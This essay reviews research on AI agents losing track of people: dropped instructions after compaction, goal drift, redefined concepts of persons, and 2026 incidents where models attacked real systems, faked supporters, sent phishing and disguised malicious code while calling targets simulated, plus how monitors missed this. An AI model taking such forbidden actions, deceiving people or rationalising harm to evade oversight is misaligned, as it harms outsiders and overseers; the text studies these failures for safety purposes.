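Newer and larger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave three models a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The researchers explicitly asked for constraints to be kept in the summaries, but Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Each summary drew on the one before, so the losses accumulated, from an average of about 0.9 rules in the first summary to about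 1.9 in the tenth.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the instructions about what not to do. Limits that protect people are often instructions of this kind. A nurse might tell a scheduling agent to book the scans and not to move Mr Okafor's appointment. If a summary drops the second instruction, the agent can still book every scan, and a manager who only counts bookings will see nothing wrong.

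### Goal drift

An agent may gradually depart from an instruction even when the instruction remains in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this goal drift in *Technical Report*. Four models managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models then received news stories and emails that pushed them toward the other goal but contained no orders to change.

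The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of available money that an agent put into suitable stocks when it was under pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift considerably.

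In another version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most drifted further from the emissions goal after a longer profit phase, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed it almost perfectly after more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were worse at selling the polluting stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones. An agent that fails to sell may just be carrying on as before, without having decided that the people harmed by climate change don't matter.

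Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drifted because the goal was too far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift rose, especially in the models that had previously drifted most. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

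Newer models resist pressure better but can inherit drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models they tested in the fund. But several drifted when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the fund experiments. If a company replaces an agent halfway through a task, the new agent may therefore pick up the old one's drift from the record of its work.

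Sticking to an assigned goal can also hurt people. Menon and colleagues had models order the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to put insured patients first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and messages urged the models to treat the sickest first. Most newer models largely kept to the insurance rule. They therefore had low drift scores, which measure how far a model departs from its assigned goal, whether or not that goal is callous. The models had information about the patients' conditions, so this was closer to letting the rule outweigh uninsured patients' needs than to overlooking those needs.

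Drift can even favour people's interests. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under rules that favoured either privacy or the usefulness of data, with comments in the code arguing for the opposite. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke a rule to export identifiable user records once the comments appealed to privacy, but almost never broke a rule to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the reverse. Told to make the records anonymous, it sometimes treated the people in them as material for the task, exporting the records in full and explaining that this would preserve data for training models.

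An agent that overlooks people has stopped registering them, at least while it makes the decision. Its language should be neutral or even cheerful, not contemptuous. A reminder is again the natural test for this. After compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, and the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13. Since 13 sessions still had them, restoring an instruction isn't always enough. A summary may already have described the task as deleting emails, and the agent may give that description more weight than the repeated instruction.

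Developers can prevent much of this loss by storing limits separately and copying them into the context after each compaction. Wang and colleagues built a tool that does this. In their main tests, it preserved over 90% of the instructions, while ordinary summaries preserved 17% on average. But a stored rule covers only what someone thought to write down. An agent that cared whether Yue wanted to keep her emails might have asked before deleting them, even after losing her instruction.

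### When people are redefined

An agent redefines people when its concept of the beings it was trained to protect no longer refers to the same beings. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes one way this could happen. An agent predicts the results of its actions using a model of the world, which de Blanc calls its ontology. Its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, those things may have no exact counterpart. In that case the goal is no longer well defined, and the agent has to reinterpret it before it can plan.

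Suppose an agent coordinates flood evacuations. Its first model of the town is a list of residents, each marked "safe" or "in danger", and its goal is to reduce the number in danger to zero. An upgrade replaces the list with a live map of buildings, phones and heat sources. Nothing on the map is labelled "resident". If the agent decides that a resident is a phone registered in the town, it will leave small children behind. If it decides that a resident is a warm body, it will send boats for dogs and may miss a man with hypothermia. The original goal doesn't specify which definition of a resident is right, because nobody needed to choose one while the list existed.

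Goal misgeneralization can produce the same mistake without an upgrade. It happens when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. If the flood agent had trained on 1,000 drills in which everyone in danger carried a phone, "rescue everyone" and "rescue every phone" would have earned identical scores, so training could not have distinguished them. In a real flood with 200 people in danger, 30 of them without phones, an agent that had learned the second goal would stop after 170 rescues and report complete success. Its concept of a person would have been wrong from the start, whereas in an ontological crisis the concept works until the agent's model of the world changes.

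Much of this is theoretical. Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in simple game-playing agents. One agent learned to run to the end of a level, where a coin had always been, and kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin. But the flood agent is hypothetical, and de Blanc described idealized agents with an explicit goal and an explicit model of the world. A language model has no such explicit goal, so it is unclear how far his account applies. None of the experiments described here shows an AI system that stopped protecting people because it acquired a better model of the world.

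The nearest observed behaviour comes from the labelling experiment. Lynch and colleagues tightened the definition of compliance so that any refusal of the operator's instructions counted as non-compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got around this by treating Anthropic as the operator. It reasoned that the refusing model had followed Anthropic's "real instructions" and had therefore complied with "the genuine operator's guidelines". The parallel is only partial, because Sonnet redefined whose instructions counted, not whose suffering did. Unlike the flood agent, it also had a reason to prefer the new meaning.

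An agent that redefines people may still detect the person it fails. The flood agent might precisely record a child as a small source of heat on a second floor without registering her as someone who could be harmed. Another agent might recognize the child as a person but give her no weight, only because she isn't a "resident". Either agent would probably use technical terms such as "unregistered" or "out of scope", and neither would need to insult anyone.

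Reminding the flood agent to protect all residents would not help, because it already does so under its own interpretation of the goal. Developers could instead give it a fixed set of borderline cases, such as a newborn, a tourist and an unconscious man without a phone, and ask which of them its goal covers. They could repeat the test after every upgrade and check that the agent's rescue plans match its answers.

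They should also vary how much the agent would gain by leaving each person out. If it always excludes the newborn, it has probably learned the wrong concept. If it excludes her only when the boats are nearly full, its reasoning is biased, which would be the closest a goal-directed agent comes to human dehumanization here. Such an agent could also conclude that there is nobody real to rescue, as models did in some 2026 incidents when their output described their targets as simulated.

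## Treating real people as part of a simulation

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems or tried to deceive real people, often while their reasoning described the targets as simulated. These incidents are the strongest evidence against the idea that AI systems lose concern for people without having a motive to. The agents had a task to finish, the harm would have helped them finish it, and they reached conclusions that made the harm seem acceptable. This resembles motivated derogation in people, except that the justification is that the targets are not real, rather than not fully human.

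The depth of the resemblance depends on whether the agents needed those conclusions to go ahead. Researchers later reran the incidents with altered evidence to find out.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models broke into real systems during such exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also didn't list the systems the models could attack.

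Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, planted a malicious program in a public software library, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead, probably all belonging to security companies that check new software. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

An internal research model lost its target, a practice machine, when the machine shut down automatically. The model ran many tests of whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a sealed copy, and broke into a neighbouring system that it took for another competitor's target. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

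Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company and its users were real but assumed they were part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read personal information about one person. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it nearly always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

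In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it said that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it identified two faults in the models themselves. One was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which the models read evidence selectively in ways that favoured what they were already doing.

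### How Mythos 5 explained reality away

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed that the software library had bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It reasoned that planting its program in the real library would be a real-world attack and not okay, and decided that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners later installed the program, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors.

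Anthropic showed each output that the model had received, without the rest of the record, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read an output as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

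Some of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies had not read the instructions about having no internet access, and someone who knows that a fire drill is due is right to react more calmly to an alarm. But a starting belief should weaken as contrary evidence builds up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the instructions made the model 99% sure everything was simulated, and that each output was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five such outputs, the odds would favour the real internet by about 5 to 2. The actual outputs were not fully independent evidence, because one very elaborate simulation could have produced them all. Even so, the model took more than 1,800 actions without systematically testing whether its surroundings were real.

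Its answers also changed suspiciously. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to planting the program, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it later fell almost to zero. It rose back to about 30% after the software summarized the context a second time, which suggests that the accumulated text was helping to sustain the denial.

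The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time.

### Rerunning the incidents with edited evidence

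If a belief drives an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic tested this by cutting each record at a chosen point, editing what the model had just seen or written, and letting the model continue from there many times.

| Model | Change to the record | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Said it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still acted out of bounds in about 45%, much as before |
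| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the system was on the live internet | Never planted the program by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Never stopped |
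| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by saying the company was real | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in 69% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against it in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, almost always only by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |

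Moderate evidence changed how Mythos 5 described the system but not what it did. In one rerun, it wrote that the library looked real and added "proceeding regardless". The flat statement worked, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to plant its program. Reminders lost more than half their effect within three turns, possibly because the model's own recent actions led it to continue.

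The internal research model's behavior depended much more than Mythos 5's on whether it believed the systems were real. Its original decision to stop was lucky, since it carried on in most reruns. But when the researchers showed it only clear evidence that the systems were real, it never attacked them and always searched for simulated targets instead. It was also franker than Mythos 5, at least partly admitting to bias every time the researchers asked.

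Opus 4.7 registered the people whose data it was taking but did not consider whether anyone had agreed to this, so the important question in its case was permission. Its answers described the company as real 89% of the time and claimed authorization 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given that authorization, the answer was always that nobody had. The question came up unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

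### The attack on a software maintainer

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, discovered similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of hacking exercises by seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

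In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Record reported that Mythos 5 also sent phishing emails to real developers. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

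AISI's choices made this behaviour easier. Willison summarized the incident as AISI accidentally attacking other companies while testing models with their safety filters off. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which left the agent believing that no solution existed within the rules. But the behaviour also appeared in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. In August, AISI still had mixed evidence about how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

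Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic considered the behaviour severe, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarized it as severe overreach and dishonesty. This verdict is harsher than Anthropic's first account of its own incidents, which largely accepted the models' explanations.

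### Admitting that the maintainer was real

AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on the same day. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They summarised the record up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer had no connection with the exercise and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

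With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section with instructions not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one flat statement was enough. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was among the last things the model read, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. The model may have been following the summary as its own plan. That doesn't excuse the model, since the summary also stated that real people would suffer the consequences.

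Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. The most common, found in 90% of answers, was that a file for an AI coding assistant suggested the maintainer was an AI or a planted character, although many human programmers use such assistants. Models also used a rule that protects outsiders as evidence that the maintainer was not one, arguing that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an outsider.

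Mythos 5 gave the most such arguments, but other models also contradicted themselves. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some models, the gap between their answers and their actions was smaller when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

### Three explanations

People sometimes convince themselves of whatever lets them continue, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 did something similar. Its invalid arguments always favoured going ahead, and it gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. As its attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. An AI judge reviewed 25 of these runs and found that in 18 the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. The motive was probably to finish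 the task, since nothing in these results suggests the human motive of avoiding painful sympathy.

Alternatively, the denial could be a habit from training. Models do much of their training on imitation websites and computers, where they are right to say "this is simulated". Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used the simulated setting to justify reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was only in a test environment. Such a habit would also produce one-sided arguments, but without a motive.

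But habit doesn't explain two facts. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the same outputs to be real, so the habit must at least depend on context. Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 didn't call their targets simulated, but assumed that the exercise included them, which was just as convenient. To distinguish habit from a motive to finish the task, researchers could give an agent the same evidence in a task that only makes sense if the systems are real, such as warning the owners of unprotected computers. An agent acting from habit would still call the systems simulated, while one motivated to finish the task would call them real.

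Both explanations assume that the model's stated belief affected its behaviour, which is doubtful for Mythos 5. Stronger evidence changed what it said but often not what it did. In AISI's reruns, models also made many attacks without stating any excuse. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words also described the environment as real in 19% of the actions where Mythos 5's text called it simulated. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

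The internal research model always stopped when it was told that the company was real, which is evidence that a model's stated beliefs can affect what it does. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 never did severe harm in runs where its reasoning described both the systems and the people as real. The false belief that a situation was simulated may therefore have helped some models to go ahead.

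On balance, the internal research model comes closer to the human pattern. It was working to finish, misread the evidence in a convenient direction and relied on that misreading to continue. In Mythos 5, the denial looks more like an excuse added after the decision. It committed to planting the program while it still readily admitted that real systems might be affected, and these admissions became rare only afterwards. If its lower view of the targets had removed its restraint, correcting that view should have restored the restraint, but AISI's 16 clarifications did not. In those runs, Mythos 5 was closer to the agents that admit a harm and proceed.

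The incidents therefore show that a task can bias a model's judgment about whom it is harming, so the loss of concern is sometimes motivated. They are weaker evidence that the bias is necessary for the harm.

### Denying that someone is real

People who dehumanize others still accept that someone is there, but a model that calls a maintainer simulated concludes that no one is. It can conclude this without changing its moral standards, and Mythos 5 wrote that attacking the real library would be wrong. Similarly, someone who shoots characters in a video game does not think less of people as a result, and would be horrified to learn that the game controlled a real gun.

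The denial also applies to people regardless of whether they belong to a despised group. If a model concludes that the whole internet is simulated, every person and company on it loses protection. And unlike the claim that a people is subhuman, the claim that a person is simulated is often true, because much of a model's training and testing involves invented people. Developers therefore can't simply teach models never to draw this conclusion.

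Anthropic found that in 24% of the simulated runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, the model accepted the computer systems as real but explained the people away as bots or actors. This comes closer to denying a mind because it singles out people, but it is still a mistake about who is present rather than a belief that humans feel little.

We also can't tell from the agent's treatment of the maintainer whether it believed the maintainer was real. Inventing supporters shows that the agent was predicting how a mind would respond to feeling outnumbered, much as Kate Manne argues that a torturer's methods reveal an awareness of the victim's mind. But the agent could have made that prediction while thinking the mind was artificial, since the designer of an exercise could build a program that gives way under pressure.

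If a model sincerely denies that someone is real, it has failed to register a person. If it would answer correctly when asked whether they are real, it has registered the person but given them too little weight, and its talk of simulation hides this.

### Why a search for contempt would fail

The excerpts that Anthropic and AISI published contain words a game designer might use, such as "persona", "sim" and "planted", and no insults to the maintainer. These words can also persist in summaries. The automatic summary in AISI's incident described real people as personas, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to replace this language before they could run their experiments. An agent that continues from such a summary may never reconsider whether the people are real.

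Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews records after the event, would have noticed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor was meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, but it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and the actions were therefore permitted. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

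Developers need to check records both with and without the reasoning, because hiding it can make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Searching for the word "simulated" would raise many false alarms, since models in tests often use it correctly.

A more useful warning sign is that the agent's judgment about whether people are real changes with its interests. Developers could give a fresh copy of the model the same evidence and see whether it agrees that nobody real is involved. They could also periodically ask the agent whether its next step would be acceptable if the people were real. If the agent's estimate of the probability that they are real keeps falling while the evidence stays the same, it is probably reasoning towards a conclusion it needs.

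### What reduced the behaviour

Letting an agent give up helped considerably. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. When it was given the same option later, while reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. The early Opus 4.6 might never have reached an outsider's computer if its command for giving up had worked.

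Clear limits also helped if the model had read them recently. A limit stated once at the start of a 30-hour task may have little effect by the end, so software should repeat it just before risky steps. The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that the limit should identify who has given permission as well as who is real.

Training may help too. Anthropic has built tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, where the model earns reward only by accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In simulated tests that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased, the released Mythos 5 had a median of 4, and a copy trained with more such tasks had a median of 2.

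Newer Claude models did less harm in simulations of the incidents. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues used a narrower measure, counting attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider across 100 scenarios.

| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's simulation | Attempted delivery of malicious code in AISI's simulation |
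|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |

Anthropic's rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they said the environment was simulated, which was true in these tests. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and when they did, they were less likely to do harm.

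The improvement is not universal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did. But GPT-6 Astra described the results it saw as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its behaviour on the real internet might differ.

The newer Claude models may also have behaved better because they recognized the test. A model that suspects the people around it are simulated may show less restraint, while one that suspects its behaviour is being tested tends to show more. In AISI's simulation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behaviour test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from greater concern for outsiders and how much from better detection of tests. They advise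 evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5 also described a real maintainer as simulated.
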